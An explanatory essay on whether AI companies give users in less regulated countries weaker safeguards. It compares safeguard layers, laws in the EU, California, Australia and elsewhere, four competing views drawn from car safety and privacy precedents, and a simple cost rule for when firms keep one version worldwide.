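# Do AI developers ship weaker safeguards to less regulated markets?

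## What a safeguard is and how it can differ between countries

A ChatGPT user in Italy who misses the deadline for proving their age loses access to their account until they pass a check. In countries without such a requirement, software estimates the user's age from how they use the account, and an adult mistaken for a teenager can keep using ChatGPT under the teenage settings without showing ID. OpenAI describes the Italian rule in *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* and the usual arrangement in *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

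Companies offer AI products of this kind across most of the world, but the laws that govern them mostly stop at borders, so companies can protect some users better than others. People in countries with few AI rules may get less safety testing, less moderation and fewer built-in limits than people in the markets that companies and regulators watch most closely. Law is only one possible reason for such a gap. The product may work less well in the local language, or the country may bring in too little money for the company to spend much on its users. If a Kenyan gets a more dangerous answer in Swahili than a German gets in German, any or all of these causes could be responsible.

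### The layers of protection

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to a product to prevent harm. Chatbots and image generators have layers of safeguards, and some layers are far easier than others to change for a single country.

Training is the deepest layer of safeguards and the hardest to vary between countries. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which the developer adjusts by rewarding the model for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. Every user of the model then gets the same numbers. A developer could train a separate copy for one country, but this would be expensive because the developer would also have to test, host and update that copy.

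In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI also commits that localization of ChatGPT will never override any rule above the "guideline" level (guidelines are the defaults that are easiest to override), except to comply with the law. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), it describes a pilot for students in Estonia that uses local curricula, and explains that a local version may change language or tone but not the substance of the facts. If a law requires an omission, ChatGPT should tell the user what type of information is missing and why. These statements of intent set a minimum, but OpenAI does not promise in them that a safeguard it adds beyond that minimum for one country will be extended to others.

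Filters work outside the model. One checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI lists the common tools in *The Brazilian Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents* (2026), including classifiers (models that sort content into permitted and forbidden), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. A company can tighten or loosen a filter for one country by changing a setting, since it can usually tell roughly where an account or connection is. xAI placed restrictions of this kind on its chatbot Grok in certain countries only.

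The operator's standing instructions, or system prompt, take even less work to vary. The company running the product places this text before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might forbid sexual role play or give the number of a national crisis line. Outsiders can rarely read it, so they depend on disclosure. OpenAI commits to being open about significant changes it makes through system messages or because of local laws.

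Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age beyond asking for it, and it visibly differs between countries. ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, what time of day it is used and the general topics of conversation. If the estimate is below 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role play and some other material. An adult can have these limits lifted by verifying their age through Persona, an outside identity company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In Italy, it may ask for both.

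Human moderators review what the filters flag and what users report. To cover a country, a company has to hire moderators who read the language and know the local slurs and politics. Nomi and Chub AI, two companion chatbot services, told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that they had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators.

Testing before release is different because the same tests can protect users in many countries. When a developer pays people to try to draw dangerous answers from a model (red-teaming) and then fixes the problems they find, users in Lagos and London both benefit, provided both get the repaired model. Protection can still differ between countries depending on which tests are chosen, especially which languages and harms they cover. Anyone online can also read a system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests made on a model around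 its release, regardless of which government asked for it.

After release, developers monitor their models for misuse and accidents. They can use the same detection software everywhere, but their duty to report what they find depends on the jurisdiction. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. The Californian statute does not give a regulator in Jakarta the right to receive these reports.

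More than one company can control a product's safeguards. A deployer builds its own product on another company's model and decides which further safeguards to add, so a carefully trained model can end up in a poorly protected app. Safeguards can also be uneven within one service. eSafety found that Chub AI and Nomi did not check inputs and outputs or do red-teaming across all the models their services use.

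### Variants, uneven performance and late launches

A market variant is a version of a product that the maker deliberately builds or configures differently for one country. An example would be a homework chatbot sold in France and Paraguay with a filter against sexual content that the company turns on for French accounts and leaves off for Paraguayan ones.

Now suppose the filter is on in both places, but the engineers trained it mostly on French and English. It misses a request in Guarani that it would have caught in French. This is uneven performance, where the same product protects some users less well than others.

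A company can also delay a launch in some countries. For example, it might add a voice mode in Paraguay in March but hold it back in France until September while its lawyers study the EU's rules. If the lawyers never approve the release and France never gets the voice mode, the company has withheld it.

A market variant is proof that somebody made a choice. Uneven performance may not involve any decision about Paraguay, but a company that knows about the Guarani problem and doesn't fix it has made one. A delay is weak evidence of weaker safeguards, because the voice mode that reaches Paraguay in March may have the same safeguards as the one that reaches France in September. The earlier release puts Paraguayans at extra risk only if the company fixes faults before the French release, or if the feature is harmful enough that people are better off without it.

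Strict rules sometimes delay a safeguard itself, as they did with OpenAI's age prediction in the EU. When OpenAI announced the feature on 20 January 2026, in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it said that the EU would follow "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements". Until then, a fifteen-year-old in Paris who had entered a false birth date lacked a protection that the company was already rolling out elsewhere.

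A company can also comply by withdrawing from a country. After eSafety put formal questions to Chub AI, the company geoblocked Australia, switching the service off for users whose connection or account places them there. This keeps Australian children away from the product unless they use a VPN, but it doesn't by itself make the product any safer for children in New Zealand.

### What "less regulated" means

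A less regulated market is a country that does not legally require the safeguard in question, or does not enforce the requirement. The same country can be less regulated for one safeguard but not for another, and the label has little to do with the country's wealth.

The United States is a flagship market, meaning one that brings a company much of its revenue or scrutiny, but its national rules are light on several matters. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers in September were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it. Later that month, News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

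AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models, the most advanced ones. But according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), no Californian rule sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and the state's new scheme for outside audits is voluntary. California therefore regulates disclosure more than it regulates the safety of the model itself.

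Brazil had no comprehensive binding AI law as of January 2025. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), a survey of 734 AI policy instruments, identified only three such laws by that date, those of the EU, China and Peru. But Brazil, a middle-income country, does have a demanding statute on children's safety online, the ECA Digital. OpenAI's published account of how it complies includes age prediction. It is less clear whether Brazilian teenagers get any extra protection from the law, since OpenAI also takes most of the listed measures elsewhere.

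Counting AI laws can also overstate how much a country regulates safety. Igarapé notes that Peru's AI law aims at economic growth and national development and gives less attention to safety.

How regulated a market is also depends on enforcement. On 2 December 2026 an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still open to visitors in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too soon to conclude that the ban has failed, and the European Commission had already sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, as it announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. But if the sites are still up in a year, the EU will be a less regulated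 market for this harm despite the ban.

### The legal map in December 2026

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed some of the dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current ones. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Until they apply, the EU is itself a less regulated market for the safeguards they require.

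The new ban, by contrast, allows providers to put AI systems on the EU market only if the systems have adequate technical protection against the forbidden material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

California's Senate Bill 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025) describes these duties and the state Attorney General's role in enforcing them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the law's starting date.

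Australia's requirements vary by product. According to AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids*, general assistants such as ChatGPT need built-in safeguards against sexualised talk and encouragement of self-harm but no age verification, while chatbots that advertise sexual conversation must check users' ages. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* lists the dates for these requirements, and eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* gives later deadlines for some age checks.

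| Place | Rules | What they demand | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Bans on certain systems; duties for makers of general-purpose models; transparency about AI output; later, rules for high-risk systems | In force 1 Aug 2024; first bans 2 Feb 2025; general-purpose models 2 Aug 2025; transparency rules and start of enforcement 2 Aug 2026; ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material 2 Dec 2026; high-risk rules 2 Dec 2027 and 2 Aug 2028 | European Commission |
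| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Public safety frameworks and transparency reports; incident reports; whistleblower protection | In effect 1 Jan 2026 | Goodwin; California Legislature |
| Australia | Online safety codes and standards | Action against child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material; protection of children from pornography and similar content | Age-restricted material: three codes 27 Dec 2025, six more 9 March 2026; some age checks by 27 June and 9 Sept 2026 | eSafety; eSafety |
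| China | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | State control over the technology; agreement with social and political priorities | In effect since 2023 | Igarapé Institute |
| India, Brazil, Nigeria | No comprehensive binding AI law; rules on single harms may still apply | Mostly strategies and recommendations | Position in January 2025 | Igarapé Institute |

The entries for the EU, California and Australia are based on official pages, except for California's starting date, which comes from a law firm. The entries for China and for the markets without a binding law are based on Igarapé's survey, which counts statutes only up to January 2025.

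Penalties also vary. A company that breaches the EU's new ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and eSafety says the maximum penalty in Australia is A$49.5 million. Either sum gives the developer of a small companion app a good reason to comply or leave the market.

### What good evidence would look like

The cleanest comparison takes the same product on the same date and runs the same test on it in two countries.

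To compare the same product across countries, researchers have to test the same app on the same subscription. They often test a model through its programming interface instead, which lets other software send it requests. This can bypass the consumer app's filters, age checks and standing instructions, which a company can most easily vary by country. Such a test could find identical behaviour everywhere even if the app's safeguards differed between countries.

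The date of a comparison matters because these products change within weeks. Someone who compared ChatGPT's age prediction in Chicago and Paris in the last days of January 2026 might well have found Europeans worse protected, but by the spring could have found no gap.

A test for differences between countries needs to send the same requests from accounts of the same age and history in each country. It also needs to repeat each request many times, because a model may refuse it once and grant it the next time. Using English in both countries keeps language out of the comparison, and a second round in the local languages, sent from both places, measures how much language adds. Separating the effect of regulation from the effect of revenue is harder and requires carefully paired countries, because strict rules and large revenues often occur together.

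Company help pages fall short of this standard. OpenAI's pages show that Italian users face a different age check, but not whether it keeps more children away from harm. The answers regulators obtain from companies are more detailed but usually cover one country. eSafety found that none of the four companion services it questioned had meaningful age checks, and that one of them, Character.AI, introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026, after receiving the questions. Regulatory pressure probably prompted that change, but it is a change over time in a single market. To learn whether there was also a gap between markets, someone would have had to open an account in Manila on the same day and see whether the age check appeared.

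## Four views of what companies do

Four groups of writers would look at that account in Manila differently. Campaigners against double standards would expect no age check unless Philippine law required one. Writers who think companies build one product for the world would expect the check to appear there once a large enough market required it. A third group would ask what language the user writes in and how much the company earns in the Philippines. The fourth would ask whether a stricter law would leave a Filipino teenager with a safer chatbot or none at all. A few writers belong to more than one group.

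### The double standard

Car safety campaigners have made this complaint the longest. In March 2015 Max Mosley, then head of Global NCAP, a British charity that crash-tests cars sold in poorer countries, told a UN forum that manufacturers were treating customers in middle-income countries as "second class citizens" (GoAuto, 2015). His reason, quoted by ANCAP, the Australasian crash-test programme, was that many new cars in Africa, Asia and Latin America still failed crash standards that Europe had introduced 20 years earlier, so manufacturers could hardly claim that they didn't know how to build safer cars. Richard Woods, the charity's chief executive, uses the phrase "double standard" in Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa*.

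Car makers reply that their cars meet the rules of every country where they sell them, according to Autocar's *NCAP calls out global safety disparity*. The campaigners see this as close to a confession, because it means the law decides how much protection a buyer gets. In RoadSafe's *Global NCAP's Car to Car Test Demonstrates Zero Star Double Standard*, David Ward, a long-time leader of Global NCAP, called double standards the "stock-in-trade" of the industry's associations.

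Digital-rights groups make the same argument about apps. Rys Farthing compared TikTok, WhatsApp and Instagram across 14 countries for the American children's charity Fairplay. In Fairplay's *New report reveals discriminatory international practices on top social media platforms* (2022), Farthing argues that one would expect a company that has worked out how to make its product better for children to give all of them the improvement. Where lawmakers don't force it to, Farthing expects "second-rate privacy and safety". Fairplay puts American and Australian children among the less protected, along with those in South America and Africa. This helps the double-standard view a good deal, because the United States is rich, English-speaking and home to the company that owns two of the three apps, so neither language nor money explains why its children would get less protection than Europe's.

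*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, is the fullest statement of this view for AI. AI assurance means assessing whether a system is trustworthy and telling others the result, for instance through audits or red-teaming. Dias says regulation is one of the main drivers of assurance and notes that most developing countries have no AI law requiring it. One of the 20 practitioners she consulted said that the companies doing assurance in poorer countries are mainly those with international clients, and do it because of rules such as the EU's AI Act.

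Dias also explains why the gap might last. The EU's rules for foreign AI companies provoked threats of tariffs, and most developing economies couldn't withstand that sort of pressure, especially if they depend on aid. AI rulemaking is already uneven across regions. Robert Muggah, in Global Observatory's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI* (2024), counts more than 470 sets of AI rules, standards and principles, many of them voluntary. Europe, the United States and China produced 63% of the total, and African countries 2%.

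A harsher view is that companies seek out lightly regulated countries rather than merely neglecting them. *Decolonial AI* (2020), an essay by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, applies two terms from research ethics. "Ethics dumping" is moving harmful or unethical practices to places with weaker protections, and "ethics shirking" is doing no more to protect people than the law demands. Their example of dumping is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy. They say it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and meant to use them later in the US and Britain. The Kenyan election doesn't fit this account well, because it came after the company's best-known American campaign, in 2016. Shirking better describes what Farthing and Ward complain about.

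Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, compare AI with the toxic waste that rich countries shipped to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s, a trade that led governments to agree the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. They warn that AI companies could in future exploit weak rules in the same way. The analogy is flawed because a factory saves money by shipping its waste abroad, whereas an AI company that removes a safeguard in one country may save nothing and may even have to pay engineers to maintain the weaker version. The comparison works better for safeguards that cost money for every user, such as human moderators.

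Only the double-standard view predicts that protection changes at the border and on the date a law takes effect. On this view, if Kenya required age assurance for companion chatbots and enforced the rule, users in Kenya would get it and users in Uganda would not, even if both groups wrote to the same chatbot in English.

### One product for everyone

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through the market. Companies obey EU law because they want European customers, and often apply it everywhere because following one set of rules is cheaper than following several. In *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, Bradford (2025) said that all the leading American technology companies use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as their global privacy policy. She left open whether they would do the same with the AI Act.

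If companies change their products worldwide to comply with the EU's AI Act, people in countries with no AI law get much of Europe's protection. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, used the draft Act to assess where this was likely. They call it a "de facto" effect when companies change their products abroad, and a "de jure" effect when other governments copy the law. They expected some of both. They listed medical devices and some software for managing workers among the likely candidates for a de facto effect. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, where each region tends to have its own products anyway.

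Siegmann and Anderljung also describe a reason, mostly unrelated to cost, that companies might keep European safeguards in other markets. The draft Act required companies to tell people when they were looking at AI-generated content. A company that shows such a label in Europe could look dishonest if it removed the label elsewhere. They thought there was only a modest chance of this effect, but companies could face the same embarrassment over many other visible safeguards.

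They wrote before the release of ChatGPT and said fairly little about general-purpose models. The EU has since published a Code of Practice on how makers of these models can comply with the Act. Henry Papadatos, who contributed feedback to the Code, describes it in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). For the most powerful models, companies must by default assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and decide in advance how much risk is too much. Papadatos thinks companies may find it easier to do this everywhere than to run a separate process for each market. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, hopes it will raise standards among developers who have been doing very little.

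The single-product view is most persuasive for these safeguards. A company can't test for Europe alone whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Europeans also wouldn't be much safer if the model refused them but helped someone on another continent, because the disease would spread. Age checks are different because a French regulator wants French children protected, and a company can satisfy it by changing what users with French accounts see.

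Even sympathetic writers attach conditions. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) expects EU requirements to spread if meeting them costs less than maintaining a separate regime for each country, and mainly to countries that import AI rather than build it. He imagines a compliance team deciding whether to prepare its safety reports for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can use. If every regulator designs its own template, the team will end up preparing five packages. His argument is mostly about paperwork, though. It is useful for an Australian regulator to learn from the EU report what the company tested, but Australians are safer only if somebody acts on the results.

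There are early signs that the EU AI Act influences companies outside the EU. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. But a Texas company that sells to Germans has to follow the Act anyway, so mentioning it is not evidence of what the company does for customers in Peru.

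Bradford herself has become more doubtful. In an interview with the IT firm Sogeti, she said that Europe's regulatory leadership has peaked. Companies used to adopt the toughest standard everywhere to keep things simple. Now doing so might get them punished elsewhere, for instance if they removed speech in the US that European law forbids. Some may therefore run different configurations in different regions. The article *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* also warns that the theory may overestimate the Act's global impact.

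The single-product view predicts that protection in a country depends on laws passed elsewhere. A safeguard that the EU requires would reach users in Kenya at about the same time as users in France, whether or not Kenya had passed its own law. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, it would also have delayed those protections in Kenya. A Kenyan law stricter than the EU's would do little for anyone outside Kenya, because the Kenyan market is too small to determine what companies ship elsewhere.

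### Language and revenue

Another group of writers agrees that some users get worse protection, but thinks the cause is the languages those users speak and the money they bring in, not the law.

Developers do most safety training and testing in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that what a model learns about safety in English doesn't transfer reliably to other languages. The imbalance starts with the data. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), 113 of the 144 safety datasets in one survey were exclusively in English, and safety data is scarce even in other languages with plenty of digital text. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that safety training needs examples people have labelled by hand, which are even harder to find in a small language than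 ordinary text. Safeguards can therefore be weaker in some languages without any developer intending it.

Fixing it takes more than translation. Dias, who also belongs in this camp, describes how evaluators in India adapted BBQ, a standard test for social bias in language models. The original covers race, religion, disability and several other traits but not caste. Before running any experiments, the Indian team had to go through the question templates by hand, removing, changing or adding to them, and hire people to check that the results made sense in India. They then translated the templates into seven languages by machine, had human translators check the translations and devised new ways of scoring. A company that wanted to cover everyone would have to repeat this work many times, since fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak English.

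Whether a company pays for that work depends partly on what it can earn. CEPA's *AI Has a Language Problem* says fierce competition draws money towards a few frontier models built for the dominant languages. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, adds that the world's poorest communities may never bring in much revenue, even for a local AI company. It also says that a company that pays to collect language data and then shares it helps its competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for another to go first.

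Janny Leung applies similar reasoning to social media in *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*. The *Series Editor's Preface* summarises her charge that platforms put profit first when deciding which languages to support and spend less on moderation for speakers of the others. Dias reports that India and Brazil have the second and third largest shares of visitors to ChatGPT, at 16% and 5.8%. But having many users doesn't necessarily lead companies to spend more on a country, because each user may bring in little revenue.

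If these writers are right, a new law in a small market would achieve little. The government could fine a company for unsafe answers in the local language, but the fine wouldn't produce trained annotators or a dataset, and the company might find it cheaper to leave. Their argument leaves room for other government action, because they are pessimistic only about what markets will do unaided and what a small country can achieve with fines. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, recommends that policymakers support the creation of multilingual datasets.

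Language and revenue are separate causes with different effects. If language is the cause, a Swahili speaker in Berlin gets the same poor protection as one in Nairobi, while an English speaker in Lagos does as well as one in London. If revenue is the cause, an English speaker in Nigeria would wait longer for a human moderator than an English speaker in Canada. EU law covers Estonians as fully as Germans, but far fewer people speak Estonian than German. If a model refuses a dangerous request in German and grants it in Estonian, a difference in law can't be the reason. Neither the double-standard view nor the single-product view gives any reason to expect a gap between two languages under one law.

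### Access

Some writers on poorer countries dispute the assumption, shared by everyone cited so far, that weaker protection leaves people worse off. They point out that a strict rule can also delay a useful product, raise its price or keep it out of the market.

*When Good Intentions Go Global*, an essay from the website GlobalSouth.AI, argues that EU safeguards act as a "poverty tax" on countries that have little data and few trained auditors. According to the essay, Europe can tolerate the wait while companies complete their risk assessments, but in countries short of doctors and credit the delay can lead to deaths. It adds that systems Europeans call "high-risk" may be "high-opportunity" elsewhere. For example, lenders such as Tala and Branch use records such as phone data to decide whether to lend to people with no banking history. The essay predicts that if Latin American governments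 copied the AI Act, small lenders of this kind would close or sell up because they couldn't afford to comply.

The lending example is fair, since the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. The drought example is weaker. The essay says EU-style rules would treat Kenyan software that predicts droughts as high-risk, but advice to farmers is not on the Act's list. All these cases are forecasts rather than records of products that people lost, and most concern small local companies. OpenAI or Google could easily afford the audits, so the risk with them is that they decide a small market isn't worth the trouble.

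The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) offers a milder version. It argues that one country can't simply copy another's rules, because countries that make AI and countries that mainly use it have different interests, and the risks vary with culture. It mentions an Indian advisory that told technology companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, a requirement the government dropped after the industry objected. But the institute only partly agrees with the access camp, because it denies that regulation and innovation necessarily conflict and says that doing nothing is not a neutral choice.

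Arguments about access apply in rich countries too. Bradford notes that social media companies have turned off certain features in Europe to comply with EU law. Europeans who wanted those features lost access to them, whether or not the law was worthwhile overall.

Some car makers have said they must build cheap cars to draw buyers away from motorbikes, which suggests that even a poor car can make a family safer. In Autocar Professional's *Global NCAP looks to eradicate zero-star-rated cars by 2020*, Ward answers that there is no evidence for this and that an airbag can cost as little as $50. A similar exchange could arise over a chatbot that gives medical advice. Its defenders would compare it with what people would otherwise have, such as no doctor within a day's travel, rather than with a clinic in Berlin.

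Ward's reply also applies here. The defence works only if the chatbot replaces something worse and the missing safeguard would have kept people from getting the chatbot. A company that already runs a filter in France could often switch it on in Kenya at little cost. In that case, access doesn't justify leaving the filter off, unless it also blocks things that Kenyans need.

The same product may also do more damage in a poorer country. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) lists several reasons, including weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and high trust in technology. The paper focuses mainly on future systems, but it cites Myanmar, where the internet brought people information and economic opportunities but also hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

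A poorer country may still reasonably accept more risk than Germany would, but only if someone there has weighed that risk. When a government has no rule because it lacks the staff to write one or fears tariffs, that doesn't show that its citizens made a trade-off.

The access view is compatible with any of the others, since companies could protect Kenyans less and Kenyans could still gain from the product. If it is right, people who get a product with weak safeguards should end up safer or better off than similar people who go without it, and a strict law in a small market should more often leave people without the product than improve it.

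### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. **Is it cheap to make a market variant?** The single-product view needs the answer to be no. It probably depends on the layer of protection, since filters and age checks are far easier to vary than training. Both camps could then be right about different safeguards.

2. **Do companies make variants when it is cheap?** The double-standard view needs them to. They might not bother, or they might fear the headlines. OpenAI, for instance, takes most of the measures it lists for Brazil's child-safety law in other countries too. A company that could easily have given Brazilians a separate version and didn't is evidence against the campaigners.

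3. **Is law the cause?** A gap between two countries with different laws may have come from language or revenue, and even a deliberate variant may have another origin. According to Autocar, Renault strengthened the Brazilian version of its Kwid after a public outcry over a failed crash test. Pressure from the public did there what the double-standard view expects of a statute. The best evidence would be a safeguard that appeared when a law took effect, in a place where the language and the revenue had stayed the same.

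4. **Does a rule in one country raise the level of protection there, or only remove the product?** Australia has seen both. Character.AI added age assurance for Australians after questions from the regulator, and Chub AI blocked the country. Withdrawal can also be half-hearted. Campos said in August 2025 that Meta had not signed the EU's Code, and that it had added something like a notice to its model downloads telling people not to deploy the model in the EU. He doubted that regulators would accept this as compliance. How much a withdrawal matters depends on the product. Few parents will miss a sexual companion bot, but a translation tool that a hospital relies on is another matter.

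## When it pays to build one version for everyone

Car makers had to choose between one version and several long before AI companies did. California has led the other American states on exhaust standards since the early 1970s. A manufacturer could build a cleaner car for Californians alone, or avoid making two versions by selling the cleaner car in every state. In *Trading up*, the political scientist David Vogel (1995) used the term "California effect" for a strict market's tendency to raise standards elsewhere.

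The evidence for the California effect is better for cars than for pollution in general. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards at home. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at spending on all kinds of pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. This difference makes sense if standards spread because of cost. A car maker saves money by selling the same car in Ohio as in California, but an Ohio steel mill saves nothing by fitting the filters that a Californian mill needs.

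*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the idea to the EU and the rest of the world. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions. The market must be too big for companies to ignore, and its government must be able to regulate and willing to write strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move to another country, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it better to follow one standard than to split their production.

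Bradford says this last condition, "non-divisibility", matters most in the theory. Sometimes the law makes splitting impossible. Two global companies, for example, can't merge in some countries and stay separate in others. Sometimes the technology is hard to separate. Sometimes a company could make several versions but would lose the savings from making one product in bulk.

### A rule for a single safeguard

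Siegmann and Anderljung turn this last condition into a comparison of profits in the countries without the rule. If the company sells the compliant product there, it earns the revenue minus the per-user cost of running the safeguard. A non-compliant product might earn more, but the company would then have to maintain two products. The cost of developing the safeguard doesn't affect the comparison, because the company has already paid it to stay in the regulated market.

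For one safeguard, the comparison comes down to a short rule. The company keeps the safeguard everywhere if

**N × L < F**

N is the number of users in markets that don't require the safeguard. L is the yearly revenue the company loses per user by keeping the safeguard in those markets, plus the safeguard's yearly running costs per user, such as moderators' wages. F is the yearly cost of maintaining a second version without the safeguard.

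In an invented example, a chatbot has 40 million users in countries that don't require age checks, and the checks put off enough of them to cost the company $0.50 per user per year, or $20 million in total. If a switch that turns the checks off by country costs $1 million a year, the company gains $19 million a year by building it. But if the safeguard is part of the model's training, offering a version without it means training a separate model. If that costs $50 million a year, the company would spend $50 million to save $20 million, so it gives everyone the safer model.

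At the same loss per user, the switch is worth building unless fewer than 2 million users remain in countries without the requirement. So for a cheap setting, a law in one big market may not help users elsewhere until most of the other large markets pass similar laws.

Small countries can't rely on their size to protect them either. A country with 200,000 users would never justify a switch of its own, but N covers all the markets without the requirement. Once the company has built the switch for the larger markets, adding another country costs almost nothing.

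A country's wealth affects L in two opposite ways. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user brings in $20 a year in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, and that an age check drives away 2% of users in both. The check costs the company 40 cents per user in the rich country and 2 cents in the poor one, so the company has less reason to remove it in the poor country. But human moderation at $1.50 per user costs more than a user in the poor country brings in, so a company might hire moderators only for the rich country even if neither country's law required them.

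### Early and late forks

The cost of a second version depends mostly on how deep in the product the two versions separate, or "fork". Siegmann and Anderljung use "early forking" for cases where a company has to change something fundamental, such as the training data. A company that forks early loses much of AI's business advantage, which is that a model is expensive to train but fairly cheap to offer to more customers.

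Making a separate version for one market late in development can be as simple as turning off a feature. After a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe but not elsewhere.

Differences between countries should therefore appear in product settings, age checks and staffing, and rarely in the trained model. Staffing hardly requires a second version, since the company can hire fewer people for some countries. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. They expected that number to grow almost in proportion to the number of users unless software could do the work.

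The prediction about trained models is less certain than it looks, because a developer can fine-tune a finished model (give it a short extra round of training) instead of training a new one from scratch. Siegmann and Anderljung considered it an open question how far fine-tuning and filters could bring a model into line with the law. If these methods work well, a company could make a compliant copy for Europe and leave the original unchanged, though it would still have to test and host both.

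Online privacy is a good test of the rule. A second version is cheap because a website can guess a visitor's country from the connection, and the safeguard is expensive because many sites earn money from tracking. The rule therefore predicts two versions, and researchers have mostly found them. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* followed the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages for two years from November 2017, a period that included the start of the GDPR. Most American services promised Europeans more protection than they promised Americans.

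Privacy policies are only promises, but measurements of tracking support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study of visits to the same 525 popular sites from ten countries. Visits from EU countries triggered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers.

These results fit badly with Bradford's remark that the leading American technology companies use the GDPR as their global privacy policy. Both could be true if those companies behave differently from the average website. But Frankenreiter complains in ProMarket that most claims about California effects rest on little more than anecdotes.

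Some evidence supports Bradford. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. After the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their connections to outside technology providers, even those with audiences outside the EU, which the law didn't bind. A website can reduce tracking for everyone and reduce it further for Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung also cite a count that found 58% of popular websites let Americans both delete their data and take it elsewhere. Few people use these rights, so they probably cost websites little, whereas less tracking affects every visit.

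Fuel economy is the opposite case, because a second engine design is expensive. In 2009 Japan began to subsidise fuel-efficient cars. Ito and Sallee (2026) estimate that most of the resulting cut in carbon emissions came from cars sold in the United States. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, puts the cut at 0.75 megatons a year in Japan and 2.27 in the US. *Global Policy Spillovers* (2026), the university's summary of the research, explains that one design for all markets can cost less than separate product lines. However, American drivers also save on petrol, so the car makers may have lost little or no revenue by selling them the efficient version, whereas few people see an age check as a benefit to them.

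### Leaving the regulated market

A company can also avoid the safeguard by giving up the market that requires it. Let P be the yearly profit that market would bring with the safeguard on, before the cost of complying. Let C be the yearly cost of complying, including audits, reports and the fines the company expects to pay. The company makes more money by leaving if P is less than C plus the smaller of N × L and F.

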